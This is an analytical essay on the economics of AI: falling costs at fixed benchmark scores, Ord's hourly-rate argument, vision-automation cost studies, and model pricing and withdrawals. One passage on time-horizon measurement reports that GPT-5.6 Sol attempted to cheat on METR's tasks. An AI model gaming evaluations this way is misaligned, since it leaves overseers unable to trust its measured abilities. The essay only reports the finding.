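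The more likely reason general models trail specialist programs at chess is that nobody has had a reason to pay for the training. Researchers at DeepMind showed in 2024 that a transformer, the kind of network inside most language models, can reach a rating of about 2,900 against players on the website Lichess without calculating moves ahead. The model had only 270 million parameters and learned from ten million games annotated by the chess engine Stockfish. A general model's developer could add such training, but few customers would pay for it when Stockfish is free.

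Bloomberg's specialist model lost to GPT-4 on most public tests, even though the company had a unique archive of private data. Those tests may not have needed anything in the archive, and Bloomberg's internal tasks might show a larger benefit. The MedMeta experiment suggests that documents help most when a system can consult them as it answers. If so, the owner of private data could get most of the benefit by connecting it to whichever general model is best at the time, without training a model. OpenEvidence's largest lead was in the quality of its sources, which fits this explanation because the company has licensed leading medical journals and the general models had only the open web.

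Small models cost less to run, but their size does not explain high accuracy. In the matched pairs, specialist training at a given size either raised accuracy slightly or lowered it a lot. In the better cases, such as MedGemma, it can let a small model do the work of a somewhat larger one, which is worth paying for when the model will be used many times.

Weather and protein models have another advantage because their inputs and outputs aren't language. GraphCast takes in and predicts the state of the atmosphere at about a million points on the globe, and its network connects neighbouring points. A language model would have to express the same state as millions of tokens, which would be slow, expensive and probably less accurate. Training on a broad range of human tasks doesn't make such a system cheaper to build, since text contains very little of what it needs to learn.

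General models can still use these narrow systems as tools, which adds the cost of the narrow system to that of the general one. General models don't always use tools well. Han and colleagues gave eleven of them web search, and gave ten of those a program for running code as well. All eleven scored higher on the science questions, with the best rising from 54.9% to 56.1%. With tools, the models corrected 708 wrong answers but changed 250 right ones to wrong, most often because they badly combined what they had found with the original evidence.

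## Cost per task and the price of a fixed level of ability

The price of reaching any fixed benchmark score falls many-fold each year, while the cost of the hardest tasks a new model can do may be rising. These trends seem to conflict because the first is measured on the same task over time, and the second on harder tasks as stronger models appear.

### How fast the price of a given score falls

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) summarise Epoch AI's study of what it calls the price of thought. For five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, the study found the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates since 2023. The price fell by an average of 47% a quarter, which compounds to a roughly 13-fold fall in a year.

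Their main example is GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025 a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% at about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, did as well for $0.0004 a question, 725 times less. The 75% appears to be a score corrected for guessing, since Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* puts the threshold at 81.25% of answers correct. On questions with four options, guessing gets 25% right, and 81.25% is three quarters of the way from there to a perfect score.

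The price in the example fell much more than the trend would predict. At 47% a quarter, it would have fallen about 45-fold in six quarters, to two thirds of a cent. Roodman and Bye find that prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by 66% a quarter, slowing to 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, some of the early fall is lost profit, not a drop in the cost of running the model. The rate also varies by subject, with prices falling 7- to 10-fold a year on game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics.

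Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, a paper from MIT first posted in November 2025, reach a lower figure. They recovered old token prices from archived web pages of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, and took the cheapest provider of each model between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model had used when Epoch AI tested it, which gives the cost of the whole test. Then they fitted

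log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t

where t is time and logit(score) is the natural logarithm of score/(1 − score). The logit stretches the scale near the top, so that going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in cost among models with the same score. The main results use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both cost and score.

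| Test | Observations | Yearly fall in cost | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 53 | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (contest mathematics) | 42 | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 13 | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

A factor below 1 means costs rose, so the software data don't rule out an increase. This is a serious gap because much of the money is in software. Epoch AI's 13-fold figure falls within the intervals for mathematics and software and slightly above the interval for GPQA Diamond.

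The rate at which prices fall depends even more on the level of ability than on the subject. The price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. Gundlach and colleagues also ran the calculation for open-weight models alone. Anyone with suitable chips can run these, so providers can't add much profit to the price. Costs still fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA and 4.7-fold on AIME. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.4, which leaves roughly threefold a year for better methods.

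Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a far slower fall by measuring how list prices per token changed at constant ability across all the models on sale. Zhu estimated the models' ability from 4,605 benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, prices at constant ability fell about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold. Other ways of handling errors in the ability scale gave annual falls of 29% to 59%. Half of the total fall came in two months, when cheap new models arrived, and there was no fall in the first seven months of 2026.

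Zhu's index tracks the price of tokens, so it misses any saving from models that need fewer of them, and it averages over expensive models that a careful buyer would avoid. But even the cheapest token price among models above the middle of the January 2025 ability range fell only 37% a year, close to Gundlach and colleagues' figure for their lowest band. The very fast declines seem to apply to abilities that models had only recently gained. Zhu also tried to estimate the price of completed tasks, but the intervals ranged from large falls to large rises, and the November version of the paper withdraws an earlier claim of a decline. Its data include only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's estimate, too few to test that estimate.

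Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, asked how much of the fall in prices investors are paying for, since AI companies sell at a loss. The accounts described earlier suggest that investors can't be paying for most of it. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 more than covered the cost of serving its customers, and its losses came mainly from research. Even if companies had gone from charging full cost to charging a tenth of it, that would explain only one tenfold drop, which is less than a year of the measured trend, and they couldn't repeat it.

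### How far open models trail

Open models limit how long a developer can charge a premium, because once an open model has an ability, any firm can sell it for little more than the cost of running the chips. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that even open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card lag the best models by a year or less on several measures, including GPQA and user ratings. Gundlach and colleagues found that by November 2025 open models made up much of the low and middle price range on GPQA Diamond, while closed models were the most accurate.

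The gap was also small on some practical work in July 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reports that the open Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 53 on an engineering index from Artificial Analysis, against 55 for Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. Leading developers also sometimes lower prices themselves before open models catch up, as OpenAI did with the model that answered the GPQA questions so cheaply.

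The lag is probably longer in ordinary work than on benchmarks. Many cheap models get their scores through distillation, and Epoch AI's staff think that heavily distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and fail more easily on other tasks.

### Ord's hourly rate

The research group METR measures how long a task a model can complete half the time, counting length by how long the task takes a skilled person. This length, the time horizon, has grown exponentially for years. In December 2025 Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, asked what the growth had cost. His measure is an hourly rate:

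hourly cost = cost of the model's attempt / hours the task takes a person

If a model's time horizon is two hours and an attempt costs $30, the cost is $15 for each hour a person would need, however long the model itself takes.

METR's total spending on a model overstates what the model's performance required, because METR runs each model until extra spending brings no improvement, and sometimes goes far past that point. Ord instead used a METR chart that plots task length against money spent. On its logarithmic axes, every constant hourly rate is a straight line with a slope of 1. The lowest-cost line that touches a model's curve marks the model's cheapest hourly rate, which Ord calls the sweet spot. Beyond it, each extra dollar buys less additional task length than the last.

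At their sweet spots, the models cost between 40 cents an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (o3), compared with $120 for a human engineer. Longer tasks cost much more per hour. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour at the point where its performance levelled off. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. At that rate, each attempt by o3 costs $525 and half of them fail, while an engineer would do the same job for $180.

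Because of those failures, the model has to cost less than the engineer to save money. Suppose a firm tries the model first, calls in the engineer when it fails, and can spot failures at no cost. A 45-minute task then costs about $10 for GPT-5 plus, half the time, $90 for the engineer. That averages about $55, compared with $90 for using the engineer alone. A two-hour task costs $240 for the model plus, half the time, $240 for the engineer, which averages $360, or $120 more than using the engineer alone. At a 50% success rate, the model saves money only if it costs less than half as much as the engineer.

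Models with longer horizons also had higher hourly rates, both at their sweet spots and near the point where performance stops improving. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising, and expects practical uses to fall increasingly far behind METR's trend. He acknowledges that the chart includes few models and that he compared cost with task length, not release date. Some curves also jump at the end because the model did not submit its answer until then. Ord was puzzled that OpenAI's models looked so expensive. METR had estimated their prices from those of the older o1, and the true costs might be several times lower, which would remove the most striking comparisons with human pay.

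The time horizon has since become hard to measure. METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol gave about 11 hours if METR counts attempts to cheat as failures, 71 hours if it drops them and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes, according to Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy*. For the same total cost, the cost per hour would vary roughly 24-fold depending on that choice. METR does not consider any of the three measurements robust.

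### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) mainly responds to Ord's argument about reinforcement learning, but it also discusses the hourly rates. It accepts that running costs can be high at first, but objects that Ord compared only models that were among the best at their release, so his comparison leaves out how quickly the same work gets cheaper afterwards.

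Epoch AI's main evidence comes from FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. Reaching a score of about 27% took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. The newer model's tokens cost more each, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, equivalent to roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI's very rough overall estimate was that costs fall 5 to 10 times a year. At the fast end of that range, a job that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after.

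Epoch AI expects the decline in the price of a fixed level of ability could slow. Models below a certain size may be unable to handle general work, however well they are trained. Part of the measured decline may also come from benchmarks that suit distilled models.

### The same task in successive years

Neither side disputes much of the other's data, and a made-up example shows how both can be right. The example starts from Ord's figure for GPT-5, a two-hour task at $120 an hour. It assumes that each year the longest feasible task triples in length, the hourly cost of the newest work doubles, and the cost of any task a model can already do falls to a fifth.

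| Task length | Engineer | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | $240 | $240 | $48 | $10 | $2 |
| 6 hours | $720 | not feasible | $1,440 | $288 | $58 |
| 18 hours | $2,160 | not feasible | not feasible | $8,640 | $1,728 |
| 54 hours | $6,480 | not feasible | not feasible | not feasible | $51,840 |

Epoch AI bases its argument on how the price changes within each row, where it always falls sharply. Ord instead compares the first price in each row, which rises from $240 to nearly $52,000. Relative to the cost of the engineer, that first price rises from the same amount to eight times as much.

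A new ability becomes affordable after ln(r)/ln(f) years, where r is the model's starting cost divided by the engineer's and f is the factor by which prices fall each year. In the example, that takes 5 months for the six-hour task, 10 months for the 18-hour task and 15 months for the 54-hour task. Ord is right that practical use falls further behind what is feasible, though the wait for any one task does end, as Epoch AI says. The length of the longest task that a model can do for no more than an engineer's pay still grows 2.2-fold a year, compared with 3-fold for the longest feasible task. If prices fell only 1.7-fold a year, as in Gundlach and colleagues' lowest band, it would grow 1.6-fold a year.

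Gundlach and colleagues found that each year the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10, while the cost of running the best model of the day rose by a factor of 3 to 18 because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress came with higher spending per question.

Falling prices also change how often a task must be done before a narrow system is the better buy. In the earlier break-even example, a general system cost 1 cent per use and a narrow one 0.1 cents, and the narrow system was cheaper overall above 550 million uses. If a year of progress cut the general system's cost per use to a fifth and cheaper chips cut the narrow one's by 30%, the threshold would rise to about 3.8 billion uses. To get the general system's saving, the buyer has to move the task to a newer model and pay part of the adaptation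 cost again. The real shift is probably smaller, because developers of small specialist models can use many of the same improvements.

### From the list price to the real one

Companies publish prices per million tokens, with a higher rate for the text a model writes than for the text it reads. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* converts these prices into a cost per task by multiplying each one by the number of tokens the model uses on the firm's set of tests. The July 2026 figures below come from The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks*, except the Claude Opus 5 figure, which comes from the cloud company DoiT.

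| Model | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $50 | $2.75 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $5.00 | $25 | $2.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30 | $1.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 | $15 | $0.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.00 | $6 | $0.21 |

GPT-5.6 Sol has a higher list price than Claude Opus 5 but costs half as much per task because it uses fewer tokens. Conversely, Claude Sonnet 5 belongs to a cheaper line than Claude Opus 4.8 but costs more per task at its highest effort setting and without a promotional discount. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reports that the model wrote about 40% more tokens per task than its predecessor and took about three times as many turns, the steps in which a model acts, reads the result and decides what to do next.

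Turns are expensive because the model normally rereads the whole record of its work at each one. If every turn adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 210,000 tokens in a 20-turn task and about 5 million, or 24 times as many, in a 100-turn task. George, a speaker from Artificial Analysis, gave 20 to 100 turns as the range for agent tasks, according to Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*. Providers charge less for text the model has read before. For Claude Opus 5, the discount is 90%, but storing new text for reuse costs 25% extra (Artificial Analysis, 2026). At those rates, the reading costs about 22 cents for 20 turns and $3.10 for 100, compared with $1.05 and $25 at full price.

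The strongest model usually costs much more for a modest gain. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that in June 2026 the full set of tests cost $9,940 to run with Claude Fable 5 and $4,970 with Opus 4.8, and that Fable 5 scored 5.7% higher. In the July comparison of business tasks, Fable 5 cost $3.48 per strategy and operations task and the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 3 cents, with a 12-point difference in score. A firm that uses the newest model for all its work pays that model's price even for tasks that cheaper models could already do a year ago.

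Retries add to the cost of a task. If a model succeeds with probability p and each attempt costs C, the expected cost per success is C/p. DoiT uses this formula, which assumes that attempts are independent and that somebody can tell when one has worked. Checking can easily cost more than the attempts. The next table uses made-up success rates and assumes that an engineer paid $120 an hour spends five minutes checking each attempt, which adds $10 per attempt.

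| Model | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success | Cost per success with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $1.04 | 60% | $1.73 | $18.40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $2.03 | 80% | $2.54 | $15.04 |

Including the cost of checking reverses the ranking and makes token prices nearly irrelevant. If both models' token prices fell fivefold, the cost per success would drop by only about $1.40 for Sol and $2 for Opus 5. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article also noted that the cost of finished work includes retries and a person's approval, and predicted that this cost would fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. Nobody has yet published a price series for finished work that could test the prediction.

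## Which jobs are cheap enough to automate

A firm that gives a task to AI pays for tokens and for fitting the system to the workplace. Automating the task saves money only if the total is less than the pay of the people who do it now. Economists call a task "exposed" to AI if a system could do it. Many exposed tasks aren't worth automating, because too few people do them in any one place.

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a small bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Checking ingredient quality makes up about 6% of their duties. A camera and a trained model could do the checking, but this would save only about $14,000 a year in wages.

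### What a custom vision system costs

The team, mostly from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was the first to start from what a job requires and calculate whether a firm would choose to automate it. They studied computer vision, software that interprets images, because researchers already understood its costs fairly well. They picked 414 tasks that this software could do, such as inspecting products for defects, from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations.

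They then asked people who knew each job for the highest error rate a worker could have and still count as qualified. A cost model converted that standard into the number of labelled images and the amount of compute needed to meet it.

The engineering cost figures came from a real project in which IBM built a forecasting system for a client. Six IBM engineers at $40,000 a month each, four of the client's engineers and a little of an expert's time cost $1.765 million over six months. Maintenance cost another $242,840 a year. Over the five years that Svanberg and colleagues expect a system to last, engineering costs total $2.87 million at a 5% discount rate, not including the cost of labelling images.

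The bakery would save about $65,000 over the same period. A firm would need about 220 bakers doing the same check to cover the engineering cost. Even a minimal project, with two engineers and free data and compute, would cost about $720,000 and need 56 bakers to break even. Svanberg and colleagues use "minimum viable scale" for the size at which AI and workers cost the same.

Vision tasks account for 1.6% of pay in American businesses outside farming. Only 23% of that pay goes to tasks that would be cheaper for firms to automate with their own systems. A firm with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9% of American firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work.

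The 23% estimate is fairly stable. Changing one cost assumption at a time raised it to 33% at most, though the bare-bones project raised it to 49%. The amount a firm pays workers for a task varies so widely that some tasks wouldn't justify a $1,000 system, while others would justify spending $100 million. Costs therefore have to fall several-fold for each similar rise in the share worth automating.

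### Why the last points of accuracy cost most

Svanberg and colleagues treated automation as all or nothing. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a study by an overlapping team, models firms that can buy a less accurate system and keep people for the rest of the work. It covers 420 vision tasks in 263 occupations. Li and colleagues estimated the accuracy each task needs by surveying 3,778 people. They call the respondents domain experts, but they recruited them online and relied largely on the respondents' own claims to know the job. GPT-4o estimated how many separate judgements each task involves, how many answers are possible and how much of the task is visual, and five researchers checked its estimates.

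To find out what accuracy costs, they fine-tuned an image model in 80 set-ups. They varied the number of categories the model had to tell apart from 2 to 500, the images per category from 13 to 1,300 and the model's size from 7,300 to 88 million parameters. The results fit a curve of the form

loss = eᵏ × (α/Dᵃ + β/Tᵇ + σ/Mᶜ + G)

where D is the number of images, T the number of training steps, M the number of parameters, and the other letters are fitted constants. Each fraction shrinks more and more slowly as its input grows.

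The next step converts loss into labour. Entropy measures how uncertain the answer is at the start, and for n equally likely answers it is ln n. Psychologists have found that the time people take to choose rises in a straight line with entropy. Li and colleagues therefore assume that a worker's time is proportional to the uncertainty the worker has to remove:

share of labour saved = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_required)

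H_task is the initial entropy, H_AI is the loss that remains after the AI system's work, and H_required is the loss that remains after a competent worker's. Suppose an X-ray could show any of 16 equally likely conditions and the radiologist has to identify the condition with certainty. That takes as much information as answering four yes-or-no questions. A system that narrows the list to two conditions has answered three of them, so it saves 75% of the time.

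The table compares two of the study's set-ups. The last row applies its default prices for data and training over five years.

| | Small set-up | Medium set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 25,000 | 100,000 |
| Training steps | 200,000 | 1 million |
| Parameters | 250,000 | 5 million |
| Labour saved, 2 categories | 80.4% | 91.1% |
| Labour saved, 500 categories | 35.1% | 75.1% |
| Data and training | $0.35 million | $19.8 million |

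Engineering adds about $3.5 million to the cost of either system. With two categories, the small system pays for itself if the visual work costs the firm more than about $4.8 million over five years. The medium system costs $19.4 million more and saves another 10.7% of the labour, so upgrading pays for itself only if the work costs more than about $180 million over the same period. Between those two figures, the firm spends least by using the small system and having people do the remaining fifth of the work.

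These training prices may be far too high. Li and colleagues list a chip that performs 4 × 10¹² FLOP an hour, but their source, Svanberg and colleagues, gives that figure per second, which is 3,600 times as fast. With the faster chip, Li and colleagues' formula puts training for the medium set-up at about $120,000 for a single judgement, not the $19 million they report, and the upgrade pays off above about $5.4 million. The $19 million matches neither speed, so it is unclear which one produced the main results. If the chip speed used was too slow, both partial automation and no automation look better than they are.

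### One firm or the whole economy

The two studies give these shares of the pay for vision work that would be worth automating.

| One system serves | Svanberg and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Of which full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | 23% | 10.8% | 2.4% |
| The whole US economy | 88% | 99.6% | 95.8% |

Allowing partial automation can only raise the share, so the lower figure for one firm must come from other changes. Li and colleagues assume higher costs, including a thousand trial runs at the start and six rounds of retraining a year instead of one. They also find that more than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, so the 10.8% comes from a small number of very large employers.

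The share rises to 96.7% once a single system serves every firm in an industry group. At that scale, vision systems could take over 24% of the work of airport security screeners, nearly all of it fully automated, because screeners choose among few categories. For zoologists the figure is 6%, all of it only partly automated, because zoologists have to distinguish more than 250 kinds of animal.

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, but their figures support this only when each firm pays for its own system. When firms share the cost, nearly all automation is full rather than partial.

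Sharing is harder than the calculation implies. A supplier has to win customers one by one, and Svanberg and colleagues cite a success rate of about 20% for sales efforts in business software. Firms may refuse to hand over the images needed for training. A system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not recognise cancer in an ultrasound scan. In their simulation, shared services that grew by 5% a year would take decades to reach their full potential.

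### The last-mile argument

Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, by members of the same team, argues from the vision results that a few general models can't spread through the economy until someone customises them for each workplace, and that this "last mile" is expensive. Svanberg and colleagues describe a manufacturer that wanted to identify its parts from customers' photographs of broken ones. A developer of a general model is unlikely to have labelled pictures of every firm's products.

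The $2.87 million estimate is for a firm that starts from an existing pretrained model, so it belongs under *a*, the cost of adapting a general system, in the break-even condition. Changing *a* from the $50,000 in the earlier example to $2.87 million would raise the threshold from 124 tasks to 407, provided that the narrow systems needed no fitting.

But a narrow system bought from a supplier also has to be connected to the firm's cameras and records, and the firm's staff have to learn to use it. If this costs the same for both kinds of system, the threshold stays at 124. Last-mile costs therefore mainly slow the spread of any kind of AI, and are only partly an extra cost of generality.

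### How much customising firms still do

Most firms no longer do the kind of customising whose cost the vision studies estimate. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey of 86 people who work on AI agents already in use, 70% relied on written instructions to an off-the-shelf model instead of further training. For firms that do fine-tune a language model, *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes two main expenses, preparing the data and paying the provider a fee based on the amount of data.

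Using AI agents still takes human work. In the same survey, 74% of respondents depended mainly on people to judge the agents' output, and 68% let an agent take at most ten steps before a person stepped in. *The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026) covers 51 successful deployments. In 77% of cases, the hardest problems were managing change, data quality and redesigning the work, according to *Stanford Studied 51 Successful Enterprise AI Deployments*, a summary by the software vendor MCPBundles. The study therefore leaves out firms that paid for the same work and got nothing.

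Customising can still pay for itself. *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (2026) counts human labour in the cost of each solved task. Supplying a model with relevant company documents for each question was the most expensive method to run but the cheapest overall, because it left people less work. But a badly planned system could cost more than having a person do the task.

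In *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering*, Kini, Chandra and colleagues (2026) describe training Google's Gemini model further on the company's internal programming records and running a blind test with 29,000 developers. The customised version needed 23% fewer rounds of revision, and about 17% more of its code survived. If the work had cost $2.87 million, that would be about $100 for each developer in the test. The same total would be about $57,000 per developer at a firm with 50.

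AI companies are now spending heavily to adapt their systems to individual customers. Many use forward-deployed engineers, who join a customer's team, find out what it needs, and build and deliver the system, as *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (2026) describes. Anthropic's *Claude Frontier Academy* (2026) commits $100 million to train 10,000 such engineers by the end of 2027, or $10,000 each. Employing them would cost far more, at $2 billion a year if each costs the $200,000 a year that Svanberg and colleagues assume for a client's engineer.

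OpenAI sends its own engineers to customers, while Anthropic's programme mainly trains other companies' staff, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic earmarks $100 million to train over 10,000 AI engineers*. ITPro's *Anthropic is investing $100 million to train AI engineers* reports that Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business have each announced investments of several billion dollars in the same kind of work. Ode, a company that helps Anthropic's customers put AI to use, launched with a $1.5 billion investment. These sums are spending by suppliers and their partners, and exclude what customers spend on their own staff and data, which may well be larger.

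Businesses would hardly need so many engineers if general models worked without fitting, so the Brookings paper was right that fitting would be needed. It was less accurate about the form this would take. A vision system needed new training data for each task, whereas an engineer who connects a general model to a firm's records can often reuse much of that work for the next task.

### Which way the assumptions push

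Several of the assumptions probably make automation look less attractive than it is. Both studies cover only vision. Svanberg and colleagues expect language models to carry over between workplaces more easily than vision models, and firms already hold a lot of text, so the share of tasks worth automating at a single firm is probably higher for language than for vision.

The engineering cost estimate comes from a single project, which involved forecasting rather than vision. Li and colleagues raised it by 21.5% to reflect growth in engineers' pay between 2018 and 2024, but didn't account for the time that AI coding tools now save. They also include the cost of a custom system for every judgement, although a firm can now show a general model a photograph and describe what to look for. A general model was much less accurate than one trained for the task in the comparison of object detectors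 described earlier, but its accuracy would be good enough for some jobs.

Both studies also fix most costs at one date. Svanberg and colleagues calculated that if the total cost of a system halved every year, half of vision work would be worth automating at firm level by 2026. But both studies assume that the price of compute falls by only 22% a year, and engineers' pay has been rising. As compute gets cheaper, labour makes up more of the total cost, which then falls more slowly.

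Neither study counts benefits beyond the labour saved, such as running a factory through the night. When Svanberg and colleagues assumed that a system was worth twice as much as the workers it replaced, the share rose from 23% to 30%.

Other assumptions have the opposite effect. Li and colleagues hold wages fixed, but if automation left more people competing for the remaining work, wages could fall, making it more attractive to employ them. Both studies also assume that a firm can separate the visual task from the rest of the job. But a baker who checks the flour while pouring it saves no time when a camera does the checking.

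The formula for partial automation has a similar weakness because it assumes that a worker picks up where the AI system stops, without checking its work. Li and colleagues cite a field experiment in which giving radiologists AI predictions did not always improve their diagnoses. If radiologists still examine the whole image, a system that narrows 16 conditions to two saves much less than 75% of their time.

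## What developers build and how quickly they release it

The vision studies calculate which systems a firm should pay for. Developers' decisions to release, shrink or withdraw a model are a different kind of evidence, because the developers have money at stake. These decisions are often made for several reasons. A company may drop a model because it costs too much to run, the chips are needed for something else, a better model is ready or the company fears misuse, and its public explanation may leave some of these out.

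### GPT-4.5, a model too expensive to keep

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, as a research preview in February 2025, and promoted its natural conversation more than its test scores. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compares two replies to a user who has failed a test. An older model gave six numbered pieces of advice, while GPT-4.5 wrote a few lines of sympathy and asked whether the user wanted to talk or needed a distraction. Testers preferred GPT-4.5 to the older GPT-4o in 57% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the type of question.

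Developers paid $75 per million tokens read and $150 per million written to use GPT-4.5 through OpenAI's API, which connects other companies' software to the model. GPT-4o cost $2.50 and $10, according to Data Phoenix. A request of 2,000 tokens with a 500-token answer cost 22.5 cents with GPT-4.5 and 1 cent with GPT-4o.

OpenAI wrote at launch that GPT-4.5 was "very large and compute-intensive" and that it had not decided whether to keep the model in the API. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called it "giant" and "expensive". Quartz reported that he said the company had run out of GPUs, the chips that run AI models, so subscribers on the cheaper plan had to wait.

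Less than seven weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from the API on 14 July 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, this was because the new GPT-4.1 did as well or better on many important tasks and was faster and much cheaper. The scores below come from the same announcement.

| | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens read | $75 | $2 |
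| Price per million tokens written | $150 | $8 |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 38.0% | 54.6% |
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | 36.7% | 48.1% |
| PhD-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 69.5% | 66.3% |
| Following hard instructions (OpenAI's own test) | 54.0% | 49.1% |

GPT-4.5 kept a small lead in science and in following instructions. In *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer wrote that GPT-4.1 fell far short of GPT-4.5. Another was sad to lose GPT-4.5 but had hesitated to use it because of the cost.

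OpenAI gave cost as its reason for withdrawing GPT-4.5, but the high price alone doesn't explain the decision, since the remaining users were paying it. The chip shortage probably mattered too. OpenAI had said at launch that it was weighing support for the model against building future ones, and chips serving GPT-4.5 couldn't be used for that work. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the company kept the model in ChatGPT for individual users.

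GPT-4.1 is as general as GPT-4.5, so customers were refusing to pay about twenty to forty times as much per token for a modest gain in quality, rather than refusing to pay for breadth. The case is weaker evidence of what a humanlike manner costs, because OpenAI made GPT-4.5's conversation more natural partly by enlarging the whole model, which is the most expensive way to do it. InstructGPT's contractors had improved GPT-3's manner for a fraction of the cost of pretraining.

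### Small general models and routers

Developers who want a cheaper product usually make a smaller general model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in three sizes on the same day, priced at $2, $0.40 and $0.10 per million tokens read. It reported that the middle one, GPT-4.1 mini, matched or beat GPT-4o on its tests of intelligence while costing 83% less. It recommended the smallest, GPT-4.1 nano, for simple jobs such as sorting text into categories. Anthropic sells a large model called Opus, a medium one called Sonnet and a small one called Haiku. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) describes a leaked draft announcement of a tier larger and more expensive than Opus.

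Developers say they build these model families to reduce cost and increase speed, and there is little reason to doubt them. The cheaper models save money by giving up some ability on hard requests while covering the same range of jobs. In the break-even condition, a small general model lowers g, the cost per use, without anyone having to pay n again for each task.

A buyer can save more with a router that sends easy requests to the small model. OpenAI estimates that a million tokens cost an average of $1.84 with GPT-4.1 and $0.12 with nano in typical use. If a router sent 80% of the work to nano, the average would be about $0.46, a quarter of the price of GPT-4.1 alone. If GPT-4.1 had to redo a quarter of nano's answers, the average would rise to $0.83, still less than half that price.

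Routers can also raise costs. In early 2025 Altman planned GPT-5 as one system combining several OpenAI technologies, including the o3 reasoning model. When it came out that August, a router in ChatGPT chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. Altman said soon afterwards that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%. The router therefore gave many free users better answers that cost OpenAI more to produce. In December OpenAI stopped switching free users to the reasoning model automatically. This saved compute and also made replies faster, so the decision can't be attributed to cost alone.

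Independent companies sell routers too. IBM's venture fund has invested in Not Diamond, a start-up whose router picks among models from different developers. *Insiders say the future of AI will be smaller and cheaper* (Edwards, 2025) reports Not Diamond's finding that 85% of companies using AI use more than one model. Not Diamond has a commercial interest in that figure being high.

### Specialist products built on general models

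OpenAI released its programming models soon after the general models they were based on. It released o3 in April 2025 and codex-1, a version of o3 with further training on real programming tasks, a month later. GPT-5-Codex came out less than six weeks after GPT-5. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which Nolan notes was the first model it had trained directly to find security flaws in software.

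A month after that, OpenAI built the same coding abilities into a general model, GPT-5.4. Another general model, o3, had similarly taken only months to overtake the specialized olympiad system described earlier. OpenAI could afford to keep making coding versions because each one reused a base model it had already paid for. It could also drop them, since customers of the general model were happy to have the coding ability included.

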